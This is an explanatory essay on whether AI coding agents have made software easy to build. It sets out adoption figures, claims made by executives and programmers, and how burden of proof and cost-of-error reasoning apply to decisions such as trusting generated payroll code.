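# Has AI Made Building Software Easy? The Claims, the Evidence and the Burden of Proof

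## How software gets built and what AI coding tools do

Software development is the work of turning a need into a computer program that people can use and depend on. Programmers write the program as source code, text in a formal language such as Python or JavaScript, and learning to write it well has traditionally taken years. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can now write it too. Since 2025, several companies have sold coding agents, AI systems built on these models that read, write, run and correct code over many steps toward a stated goal. Many people have concluded that software is now easy to build and takes little skill. Others reply that only typing the code has become easier. Who is right depends a good deal on what else the work involves.

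### From a request to a running program

Suppose a clinic wants its patients to book appointments online. Before anyone writes code, somebody has to find out what the clinic needs, and the front-desk staff know most of the answers. They know that new patients need twenty minutes and returning patients ten, that one doctor never works on Thursdays, and that in autumn the nurse deliberately puts two people into one slot for flu vaccinations. The next step is design, which means deciding what information makes up a booking, where to store it, who may see it, and what should happen when a patient cancels an hour beforehand. The programmer then writes the code and tests the page with ordinary and awkward input. Much of this testing is done by small programs that book an imaginary appointment and check the result, so anyone can run them again after every change.

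A codebase is all the source code of one piece of software. Programmers keep it in a version-control system, most commonly Git, which records every change, and teams usually coordinate through a website such as GitHub, which Microsoft owns. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, describes the usual routine. A programmer who has finished the ten-minute appointments saves the change with a short description, such as "Add short slots for returning patients". This saved change is called a commit, and the team can reverse it later. The programmer then submits one or more commits as a pull request, to be checked before they join the main codebase. In code review, a colleague reads the changes and may notice that the page treats a returning patient with a new surname as a new patient. Once the programmer has fixed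 that, the colleague merges the pull request, which means accepting it into the main codebase. At some point the team packages the result as a release, a numbered version for the clinic's patients to use, with a list of what has changed.

Maintenance starts the next morning and lasts as long as the clinic keeps the page. When two patients turn up for the same 9:40 appointment, somebody has to find and repair the fault, which is called corrective maintenance. Other maintenance is needed even when nothing is faulty, for example when the clinic opens a second site or the company that sends the reminder messages changes its system. Programmers call the whole sequence the software development life cycle. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on GitHub's yearly conference, explains the term as the path from planning through coding, testing and release. If a page stays in use for ten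 years, most of that time comes after release.

Demirer and colleagues arrange the output of this work as a hierarchy that builds from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Any statistic about AI and software counts something at one of these levels, and lines of code can rise a lot while releases rise only a little. The conversation with the front desk about flu vaccinations isn't counted at any level because it leaves no trace in the codebase.

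### Three generations of tools

Code editors could complete a programmer's words long before language models existed. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research and trade literature, traces this feature to a 1996 Microsoft tool that looked up valid names in a table and could not compose anything new. In July 2021 the AI company OpenAI published a model that could write new code from a description in English. It produced a correct Python function on the first attempt for 28.8% of 164 test problems. GitHub built the model into Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022 and became the first widely adopted autocomplete tool based on a language model. The programmer of the booking page types a comment such as "list the free slots for this doctor", the tool suggests the next ten lines, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. The programmer still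 decides what to write next and in which file.

Chatbots came next, and for a while developers copied code between a chat window and their editor. The second generation of dedicated coding tools arrived in early 2025, when products such as Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot's agent began to act on the codebase directly. The programmer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the code and tries again if it fails. Meanwhile, the programmer watches, approves changes or steps in. Demirer and colleagues call these synchronous agents because the person supervises in real time.

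Third-generation tools work unattended. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent to which a user can assign an issue, a written description of a task or fault, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a temporary computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. It then notifies the developer, who can merge the work or send it back. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either this way or like second-generation tools, so the line between the two generations depends more on the size of the task and how closely a person supervises it than on the product.

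Demirer and colleagues also set out which levels of the hierarchy each generation reaches:

| Level of output | Autocomplete tool (2022) | Agent alongside the programmer (early 2025) | Agent working alone (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | speeds up the programmer | writes them, programmer approves | writes them |
| Files | no part | edits them, programmer approves | edits them |
| Commits | no part | helps the programmer | produces them |
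| Pull requests | no part | helps the programmer | produces them, a person reviews before merging |
| Projects and releases | no part | no part | no part |

The scheme is simplified for an economic model, and the paper notes that AI can also propose designs and features for people to choose among. Still, it gives a fair picture of how far each generation of tools has moved beyond single lines of code.

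Lovable, Replit and Bolt.new run in a web browser and are designed largely for people who do not program. The user describes an application and gets a working version at a web address, often without seeing a file. Demirer and colleagues exclude such tools from their data for that reason, so their figures describe developers and have little bearing on what people who do not program can build with these tools.

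### One agent at work

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. The model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, sends it the task and a list of tools for searching the codebase, opening files, changing files and running commands. The model's reply may contain a request, in a fixed format, to use one of these tools. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user's permission, adds the result to the record of everything so far, and sends that record back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete.

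The issue reporting the clinic's double booking, for example, might read, "Two patients got Monday 9:40 with the same doctor. Please fix."

1. The agent searches the codebase for the word "booking" and reads three files: the form, the function that saves an appointment, and the existing tests. It also reads a guidance file, in which the team has noted its conventions and the command that runs the tests.
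2. It works out a plan. The function checks whether a time is free and then saves the appointment, so two patients who press the button at the same moment can both pass the check. The remedy is to make the database refuse a second appointment with the same person at the same time.
3. It edits the code, adds a message for the patient who comes second, and writes a new test that sends two requests at once.
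4. It runs all the tests. The new one passes but an old one fails, because a cancelled appointment still occupies its place in the database and nobody else can take the time.
5. It narrows the rule to appointments that are still active and runs the tests again. Everything passes. The agent commits the change and opens a pull request with a summary.

This is competent work, but the new rule forbids booking two people in one slot, which the nurse needs to do every autumn for flu vaccinations. No test failed because nobody had written one for this case. Robbes and colleagues stress how valuable a test suite is to an agent as a source of feedback, but an agent that relies on tests to correct itself can miss mistakes they don't cover. Where a codebase has no tests, the agent can write its own, but then the same misreading of the task can go into both the code and the test. A sentence in the guidance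 file or a reviewer who knows the clinic would have prevented the problem.

The loop can run for a long time, and the record often grows to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A model can take in only a limited amount at once, so the agent has to search a large codebase for the relevant parts as it works. More detailed instructions ("change module Y, use library Z") reduce the searching. Supervision ranges from approving every command to a setting that accepts them all.

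As of December 2026, the strongest models, working in loops of this kind, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they also fail some benchmark tasks. Michels and colleagues observe that since June 2024 no model has stayed the usual choice for longer than about six months. Evidence on these tools therefore goes out of date quickly, and readers of any measurement first need to know which generation of models it covered.

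### Vibe coding and professional use

On 2 February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about a new way of programming he called "vibe coding", in which one can "forget that the code even exists". It means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it. For example, a vibe coder building a booking page makes a trial appointment, sees that it works and publishes the page. The term spread quickly, and Collins English Dictionary made it word of the year.

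Michels and colleagues take their boundary from the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote in March 2025 that a person who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote all of it. Willison calls this "using an LLM as a typing assistant". Both practices may use the same agent, but they differ in whether anyone reads the pull request with the flu vaccinations in mind.

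The word doesn't separate amateurs from experts either. The programmer Peter Steinberger has described running about a hundred Codex agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read what they write. (Steinberger has since announced a move to OpenAI, which sells Codex.) Most working programmers seem to be more cautious. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), a yearly questionnaire from a question-and-answer site for programmers, 48% of respondents to the question on trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Some projects have written the distinction into their rules. The programming language Rust's maintainers ban "vibecoded" contributions, while the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, accept AI-assisted code if the contributor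 labels it.

### How widely programmers use agents

The newest figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October. In September 2026 more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). There were 110 million such pull requests in September, roughly six times the March number. These figures suggest that pull requests without an agent's draft also grew, from around 90 million to about 160 million, so agents cannot simply have taken over a fixed amount of work. GitHub points to better models, better agent tools and more use of the cloud around June, without crediting any one of them. The share covers only drafts, so it doesn't measure how many were merged or whether the software was any good.

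Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 established GitHub projects for traces that agents leave, such as guidance files and co-author lines in commits. They estimated that 22–29% of the projects had used an agent by 21 February 2026, and 32–38% by the end of May. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), the same team examined some 12,800 projects created after August 2025 and found traces in 72–76% of them, against 26–33% of the older projects at the same date in April. All these estimates may be too low, because users can switch the traces off. The estimate for new projects may also be too high, because the sample includes only those that reached a hundred commits within a few months, and if agents speed up commits, that threshold favours people who use them. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and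 their makers are not typical developers.

Surveys cover private and company work that searches of public projects miss. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April 2026 poll used agents at work every day, compared with 14% in the site's 2025 survey. By the autumn survey, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents used them daily. Respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels, so Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns against treating the answers as representative of all developers. Comparisons between the answers are probably more reliable than the totals. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, when building software with AI, 67% of developers generate code in areas they already know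 and 61% look for faults, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on.

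## Four claims behind the word "easy"

A programmer who has an agent write a familiar kind of function and a designer who publishes an app without opening a single file can both say that software has become easy to build. They mean different things by it. At least four claims pass under the word, and they rise in strength:

1. Writing code has become cheap.
2. A person without training in programming can get a working program.
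3. Such a person can build software that other people depend on, and keep it running.
4. Professional skill no longer earns a premium, so a trained programmer gets no better results and no higher pay than anyone else with the same tools.

In 2022, autocomplete tools helped people who could already program write code with less effort. They did very little for anyone else, because users still had to know which file to open and whether the suggested lines were right. So making code easier to write doesn't guarantee that untrained people can produce a working program. A working program may still fail its owner once forty colleagues rely on it. Even if untrained people could run dependable software, professionals might take on larger systems and earn more, much as accountants make a living although many people file their own tax returns. Pay complicates the last claim because it also depends on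 demand. Programmers' pay could fall because companies need fewer of them, even if no untrained person could safely run a payroll.

### Four programs that test the distinctions

Suppose the treasurer of a choir wants a small tool that reads the bank's list of payments and fills in a spreadsheet of who has paid. A chatbot writes it in a minute. The treasurer knows the members and would notice a wrong line, and nobody else uses the tool. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, counts such personal scripts among the sensible uses of vibe coding: "If it breaks, you regenerate it." Tsai (2026), in *LLMs and Software Development Roundup*, quotes Andrew Burwell, a designer who had never programmed but made an astrophotography app with Claude Code. That supports claim 2, though Burwell also stresses knowing the app's subject well. "Without training" here means without training in programming. Knowing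 about choirs or telescopes still helps a great deal, because it lets the author recognize a right answer.

A shop site that takes payments is harder. Andrej Karpathy's *Vibe coding MenuGen* describes building something close to one in spring 2025, a paid web app that turns a photograph of a menu into pictures of the dishes. Karpathy could program but had little experience of web development, and AI wrote all the code. The first version appeared so quickly that the project felt 80% done when it was closer to 20%. Most of the remaining work was done in a browser, changing settings on the separate services that handled hosting, sign-in and payments. Karpathy then noticed that the code matched payments to customers by email address, so a customer who signed in with one address and paid with another might never receive the credits they had bought. A quick trial purchase would not have revealed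 the problem.

Karpathy pointed this out, and the model rewrote the code to use a unique number for each customer. A shopkeeper with no computing degree might well have thought of customers having two email addresses. But the shopkeeper would first have to ask how the site matches payments, and a vibe coder accepts the code without looking. Karpathy concluded that vibe coding full web apps was "not a good idea for anything of actual importance". The models have improved a lot since, so the case is better evidence of what a trial run can miss than of how often today's agents make this mistake.

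The people who suffer from an error in a payroll system can't inspect the program. One employee leaves on the 12th with unused holiday, another gets a backdated raise, and the tax rules change every year. The first payslip can be correct while the rule for leavers is wrong. A developer of reinsurance software describes a similar problem in a comment on *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport. The developer had enjoyed using Claude Code on a new project, then tried it on the company's complicated older codebase. The largest change "worked for this one case and broke all other cases". One anonymous comment doesn't show how common this is, but in this case a change that looked reasonable misled a trained person, and an untrained person would have been less likely to notice the problem.

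There is also a real example of the program that works until its first change request. Tsai quotes Heshie Brody, who vibe coded a tool for a friend's business to check insurance benefits. All 37 members of staff had used it for six months, so it was well past a demonstration. But the friend kept asking Brody to fix faults and add features, because he had tried to make the changes himself by prompting and couldn't. The business had a working program but still needed someone else to maintain it. If the friend could make those changes alone with a newer agent, the same tool would support claim 3.

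### Karpathy's changing position

The post that named vibe coding made a more modest claim than its reputation suggests. Karpathy wrote that he sometimes asks for random changes until a bug goes away (reproduced in Willison, 2025), and called the results "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" (quoted in Futurism). In March 2025, according to Willison's weblog, he added, "in practice I rarely go full out vibe coding". That October he published nanochat, a codebase of about 8,000 lines for training a small chatbot, and said he had written almost all of it by hand because agents had been "net unhelpful".

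Four months later, Karpathy had reversed that judgment, writing on 26 February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reprints an anniversary post from earlier that month, in which Karpathy proposed the name "agentic engineering" for what professionals now do. They direct agents instead of writing code themselves, with "more oversight and scrutiny", and aim to give up nothing in quality. In a later talk, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy still complained that the code was "very bloaty" and brittle in places. By June, after trying Claude Fable 5, Karpathy was writing that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap".

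So Karpathy's position on whether agents work changed a great deal. The June examples, such as dashboards, bespoke single-use apps and bigger test suites, are mostly things an expert asks for and can judge. They strongly support the claim that code now takes little effort to produce. None of these posts says that a person who can't program can now look after a payroll system, although the 2025 essay did look forward to a time when anyone could build and publish an app.

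### Amodei's 90%, and the other executives

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he forecast that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. People usually omit his next point, that the programmer would still need to specify the conditions, the overall app and the main design decisions, and to judge whether the design was secure. He then predicted that AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" as well. The dated forecast concerned claim 1, while the undated one pointed towards claim 4. Fortune (2025) combined the two in its report that week, calling the 90% figure a prediction that "could kill thousands of jobs".

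The forecast that AI would write 90% of code by a set date proved wrong, even for Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the forecast, put the AI share of merged lines at Anthropic nearer 50%, with 90% on a minority of teams. By then Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" within the company, before conceding that it held for many teams but not uniformly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, so it may still have been short of 90%. If the forecast covered the whole industry, it was even less accurate. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, guessed too low. TechTarget reported that he expected the share to stay at around 20–30%, the level that Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave for his own company in April 2025. At Google,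 according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), the share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

Other executives have made similar statements. Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, which funds young companies, said in March 2025 that a quarter of respondents to its survey had codebases more than 95% AI-generated. Mark Zuckerberg expected AI to do perhaps half the development on one Meta project within a year. Most of these companies sell AI tools or invest in firms that do, so their executives have reason to quote a high number. Even so, they tend to give people a role in the process. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the 75% as code "approved by engineers". Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, says in Michigan Public's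 *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) that an engineer should review every line.

### What the share of code written by AI measures

AI's share of a company's code is usually the number of merged lines that AI wrote, divided by all the lines the company merged in the same period. The result depends heavily on which lines are counted. Redwood Research estimated that Anthropic's share in autumn 2025 would rise from about half to closer to 90% if the count included scripts that people run once and throw away.

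Even with an agreed way of counting, the same share of AI-written code can describe very different situations. If a programmer used to write 100 lines a day and an agent now writes 90 of them, the agent's share is 90%, and the time saved depends on how much of the day went on typing. If the programmer still writes all 100 and an agent adds 900 lines that nobody much needed, the share is again 90%, but the programmer has saved no time. Similarly, Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

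The figure bears on claim 1 because companies would be unlikely to merge so much generated code if it were expensive to produce. Even this inference needs caution, since managers at several companies press staff to use the tools, and Meta has set a target for the share. The figure isn't evidence about claims 2 and 3, because the people directing the agents at Google and Anthropic are professional engineers. It also doesn't settle claim 4, because an engineer who writes no code may be worth less than before, or may be worth more if the agents multiply the effect of good decisions.

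Readers still confuse the two. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* traces a viral post that turned a figure about 80% of Anthropic's merged code into one about 80% of its engineers. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports that Google staff answered the 75% figure with memes about how bad the AI was at writing code. The figure and the complaints could both be accurate, since a tool can write most of the lines and still leave its users with a lot of tiresome checking.

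### Programmers who accept cheap code and deny the rest

Simon Willison finds it plausible that AI could write a high percentage of code, and told NPR, in the story Michigan Public carried, "Our job is not to type code into a computer." The job, for Willison, is to deliver systems that solve problems, and that may take as many people as before. In March 2025 Willison called vibe coding one's way to a production codebase, meaning one that customers rely on, "clearly a terrible idea". The reason was that most professional work consists of changing existing systems, so somebody has to understand them. Willison, in *Vibe engineering*, rejects claim 4 as well: "AI tools amplify existing expertise." (The evidence on that is mixed.)

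Osmani agrees, and blames part of the confusion on the term "vibe coding", which people now use for anything from a weekend experiment to closely supervised professional work. Osmani calls directing agents well "a different kind of hard", with less typing and more reading and judging. Bruno Borges, another of the programmers Tsai quotes, says that AI "makes code cheap" but leaves design, integration and agreement among people as hard as ever, an argument that goes back to the computer scientist Fred Brooks. These writers have interests too, since programmers would like their skills to stay valuable and Osmani has a book to sell on the subject. But their position is at least consistent, and the amount of code AI now writes doesn't refute it.

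### Two arguments at cross purposes

Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on this point in an early 2026 interview, whose transcript Patel published as *Dario Amodei*. When Amodei says, "We're already almost there for software engineering," Patel asks by what metric, and observes that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already write all the lines a computer runs. Amodei agrees, calling AI writing 90% of the lines "a very weak criterion", and says people had wrongly heard a forecast that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He then sets out a scale that runs from AI writing 90% of lines, to AI doing 90% and then 100% of an engineer's present tasks, to 90% less demand for engineers.

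Amodei's complaint was fair, because critics who pointed to all the engineers still in work had refuted claim 4, which the March 2025 forecast did not make for that year. But a high share of AI-written lines of code doesn't show that AI is "almost there" for software engineering, which was the statement Patel had questioned. Patel then asked where all the new software was, much as the programmer Mike Judge had done in 2025. Amodei said that adoption takes time and cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year. Revenue shows that customers will pay for the tools, but it doesn't measure what they have built with them. Amodei's scale also leaves out untrained builders, because every step on it describes work that professionals do now.

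The other argument took place under Newport's essay. Newport describes a senior engineer who was delighted with Claude Code in January 2026 and guessed that a week's task now took two days. Some months later the engineer wrote again to say that features generated with the tool had crashed the company's product twice, and that the boss had threatened to fire the engineer if it happened again. The engineer admitted that careful review was easy to skip under pressure to go faster, and went back to writing most code by hand. Newport concluded that "outsourcing all code production to AI isn't currently sustainable".

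"I really don't see this at all in my work," one reader replied, suggesting this was because the work was mostly on new projects, with no old code to break. This reader's programs were running fine, and a few brought in money. Another, who had designed software for others to build but didn't write code, now had a long-wanted timer app and a sound controller. Newport was attacking the idea that a company can hand all its coding to agents, while these readers were defending what one person can build from scratch. Their successes and the crashes of the engineer's product are therefore evidence about different claims. The reader with the timer app came close to saying so, describing the programs as one person's work and "nothing mission-critical to businesses".

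## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

People who agree on which claim they are discussing can still disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Suppose the owner of a small company says that the office administrator, who has never programmed, could now build and run the payroll system with a coding agent. The company's only programmer says this is nonsense, and each waits for the other to offer proof. Law and philosophy have terms for describing such standoffs.

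### Burden, standard and presumption

The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim, and it falls on one side of a dispute. In *Burden of Proof*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1988) describes a customer who demanded compensation from a dry cleaner for a lost dress. The customer had lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books had no entry for the dress. Nobody could establish what had happened, so the customer, who had to show that the cleaner had received the dress, lost the case.

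The standard of proof is how strong the support for a claim must be before anyone accepts it or acts on it. In most American civil cases, the evidence for a claim only has to outweigh the evidence against it. Some civil claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, define the overall burden in a dispute by who is taking part, what thesis must be proved and what standard the proof must reach. If the programmer says "prove it", he or she would also have to say what must be proved and to what standard, with something like "show me that the administrator can produce correct payslips for a year, including for people who leave mid-month".

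A presumption is a position that stands until somebody gives a good enough reason against it. The classic account, Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836), calls it a "pre-occupation of the ground" and says it has nothing to do with probability. Courts presume a prisoner innocent without supposing that most prisoners are. Similarly, the company can reasonably keep its present payroll system, even if it is mediocre, until somebody makes a case for replacing it.

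Whoever has the presumption can win without saying anything, but staying silent is risky. In an example Walton and Macagno take from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, A wants M to invest in a property and B opposes it. If A fails to persuade M, M doesn't invest and B wins. But B can't tell how little it would take to persuade M. A programmer who stays silent while a salesperson demonstrates an agent to the owner is in B's position.

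Some psychologists doubt that ordinary arguments need a burden of proof. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat an argument as something that changes a degree of belief. The size of the change depends on what the listener already believed and on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the programmer gives the owner's claim a 10% chance and the owner gives it 60%. Both then learn that an untrained administrator elsewhere has run a home-made payroll for a year, which they judge four times as likely if the claim is true. By Bayes' theorem, the programmer should now give the claim about a 31% chance and the owner about 86%, so both can learn from the evidence without either winning the argument.

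Walton and Macagno say the same psychologists later called the use of legal burdens in everyday argument a "hasty transference", and reply that trials and conversations share an underlying structure. But their main example ends with M deciding whether to invest, and people who must decide need a cut-off. The owner has to pay people on Friday and must choose one system or the other, whereas somebody who only wants to know how much AI has changed programming can stay at 31% indefinitely.

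### Whoever asserts must prove

The oldest rule for placing the burden of proof is that whoever asserts must prove. It applies to "AI makes no real difference" as much as to "AI has made building software easy", because anyone who says AI makes no real difference is asserting that its effect on time, cost or the number of people who can build software is close to zero. To support that claim, a study would have to be precise enough to rule out a large effect. If a trial found a 5% saving in time but its results were compatible with anything from a 20% loss to a 30% gain, neither side could use it as proof.

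"I haven't seen good evidence that it makes a difference" is a more modest position. Walton and Macagno call this kind of disagreement a dissent, because only one side has a thesis and the other doubts it. Dissenters don't have to prove anything, but they can ask only that the question stay open. They can easily slip into a flat denial, which needs evidence of its own. Cal Newport's conclusion that companies can't yet sustainably hand all their coding to AI is also an assertion, and a few engineers' bad experiences support it only weakly.

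Questions can also contain assertions. Walton imagines a member of parliament who asks why the government has imposed "savage and unacceptable cutbacks", and a minister who replies by describing a retraining scheme, without challenging that description of the cuts. Similarly, a programmer who hears "Why do companies still pay developers when anyone can build an app?" and answers by listing developers' duties has accepted that anyone can build an app. Whoever asks the question should give some evidence for that claim and say what kind of app they mean.

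The rule is fair to both sides, but it doesn't specify how much evidence each side needs or what the company should do if neither has enough.

### Whoever departs from the accepted view must prove

Whately thought that existing institutions and prevailing opinions deserve a presumption. A change isn't good in itself, so those who want one should give a reason for it. They should show that something better is possible, not just that the present arrangement is inconvenient. On this view the owner has to make the case, since companies have long used trained people to build and maintain their payrolls.

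It is hard to say which view is the accepted one. Whately noticed that a presumption can differ from one party to another, so an Anglican and a Presbyterian may each stay in their own church until they hear a reason to leave. Similarly, hospital software teams and investors in AI companies each have their own settled opinion about coding agents. Walton describes a Canadian television debate that allowed for unequal starting support by polling the audience before and after, then declaring the side that gained more support the winner. This method scores the speakers fairly but doesn't show which side was right.

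Presumptions can also conflict. Whately's example is a proposal to abolish a restriction. The presumption is against the proposal because it is a change, but in his view every restriction is an evil in itself, so those who want to keep one should prove that it is necessary. If a company has always forbidden its staff to use coding agents, the presumption for existing practice favors the ban, but under the presumption against restrictions the company has to justify it.

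The accepted view has also changed for some claims and not for others. Agents draft so many of the pull requests on GitHub that, by late 2026, the burden of proof is on anyone who denies that code takes little effort to produce. But few companies have put untrained staff in sole charge of software that others depend on, so the burden there is still on those who say untrained people can do the work. That presumption is not evidence that they can't, because even if they were capable, it would have been the same until somebody tried.

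### Whoever would impose a risk must prove

Walton also accepts that safety can raise the burden of proof on one side. In an emergency, a doctor who can't tell whether a patient is in danger should presume so, provided the downsides of treatment are small enough. Someone who picks up a gun should treat it as loaded until they have checked.

This rule separates cases that the other two treat alike. A faulty script mostly harms the choir treasurer, so others have little standing to demand proof. A payroll error harms employees who had no say in how the company calculates their pay, so whoever wants to install the new system should show that it works, whether that person is a vendor, a manager or a programmer.

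But keeping the old system can put people at risk too. If the present payroll system has a known security hole and the only programmer is on leave, delaying its replacement by a month exposes the same employees to a different harm. A clinic that refuses a generated booking page may leave patients waiting on the phone. The rule works well when one choice is clearly safer. Otherwise somebody has to estimate the harms, at least roughly, and compare them.

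### How the cost of error sets the standard

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how strong the evidence must be before we accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. We would want to be much surer before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

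The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that one can be wrong by accepting a false hypothesis or by rejecting a true one. With a given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A company that rejects every generated change that looks slightly odd will keep out more faults but also throw away more good code. It needs a better test to reduce both kinds of error.

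A little arithmetic turns this into a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a program is adequate, *B* the benefit of using it if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Rejecting the program leaves things as they are and counts as zero. On average, accepting it brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

All the amounts in this table are invented:

| Program | Benefit if adequate (*B*) | Loss if not (*L*) | Accept if *p* is above |
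|---|---|---|---|
| Private script | $200 | $50 | 0.20 |
| Clinic's booking page | $5,000 | $15,000 | 0.75 |
| Payroll, with a clerk checking each payslip | $15,000 | $105,000 | 0.875 |
| Payroll, unchecked | $20,000 | $2 million | 0.99 |

The treasurer should try a script that has only a one-in-three chance of working, because little is lost if it fails. The unchecked payroll program could lose a hundred times what it gains, so the odds that it is adequate have to be better than a hundred to one.

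Suppose the owner starts 80% confident that the generated payroll program is adequate, which is odds of four to one. The program then passes a set of tests that an adequate program is five times as likely to pass as an inadequate one. The odds rise to twenty to one, or about 95%, but using the program unchecked would still lose about $76,000 on average. The owner next runs it beside the old system for three months and finds no differences, a result ten times as likely if the program is adequate. The odds rise to two hundred to one, and the program qualifies.

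The last step assumes that the two checks can catch different faults. If no employee left during those three months and no test covered leavers, both checks would have missed a wrong rule about leavers, and the true odds would be much lower.

A good record elsewhere would help, but it would have to be long. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred comparable programs are inadequate, the owner would need to see about 300 of them without a failure. For the treasurer's script, a friend's recommendation may be enough.

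The owner can also lower the standard by making mistakes less costly. In the third row of the table, a clerk checks every payslip before any money is paid out. The check costs $5,000 whether or not the program is adequate, but if the program is inadequate, it cuts the remaining loss from $2 million to $100,000. With this check in place, the program was good enough to use once it had passed its tests. Professional skill can matter even if an agent writes all the code, because someone has to know which checks would limit the loss from an error.

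The result also depends on whose losses count. If the owner counts only the company's own costs, say $180,000 in corrections and fines, and leaves out the harm to employees who miss their rent, the threshold for the unchecked payroll drops from 0.99 to 0.90. Rudner described the importance of a mistake as an ethical matter, and here the ethical judgment is largely that those employees' losses belong in *L*.

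### Can researchers leave the threshold to the user?

One objection to Rudner is that scientists can report how probable something is and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Not everyone accepts this answer. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics had good reason to attack Rudner's argument, then rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments.

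For research on coding agents, the objection seems about half right. A study that reports how often generated programs fail is more useful than one that calls them "ready", because the treasurer and the payroll owner can each apply their own threshold. But Douglas points out that scientists also take inductive risks earlier, when they choose methods, sort their data and interpret the results, and the people who use the findings rarely see those choices.

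*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after it is merged, is a good example. To count repairs, the researchers had to sort hundreds of thousands of later changes into bug fixes, new features and other kinds, using keyword rules and a language model. They acknowledge that borderline changes may be in the wrong group. They also had to treat code as human-written when it showed no trace of an agent, although its author might have pasted it from a chatbot. Readers of the final comparison can't undo these decisions, so it matters that the researchers wrote them down.

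### The comparison with medical devices

Xia and Miller also complain about the burden of proof. They write that surgical robots must pass a thorough review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can use them. Coding agents face no comparable review before vendors make sweeping promises about them and companies use them to write code for banks and hospitals. Any scrutiny of the code comes mostly from people who have already paid for the tool.

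The best reply is that most software never had to meet such a standard either. Ten years ago, anybody could write a payroll program and sell it without a licence or an official test. Software in pacemakers and airliners is an exception, and it should face the same checks whether a person or an AI wrote it. It would be strange to require a government review of the clinic's booking page because an agent wrote it, when an amateur could have written a worse one without any review.

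Medicine also requires stronger proof for some products than for others. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that only one of its two main routes, premarket approval, relies on an independent demonstration that a device is safe and effective. The other, known as 510(k), requires showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Surgical robots are an awkward example for Xia and Miller, because the agency's record under *510(k) Premarket Notification* shows that versions of the da Vinci robot took the 510(k) route.

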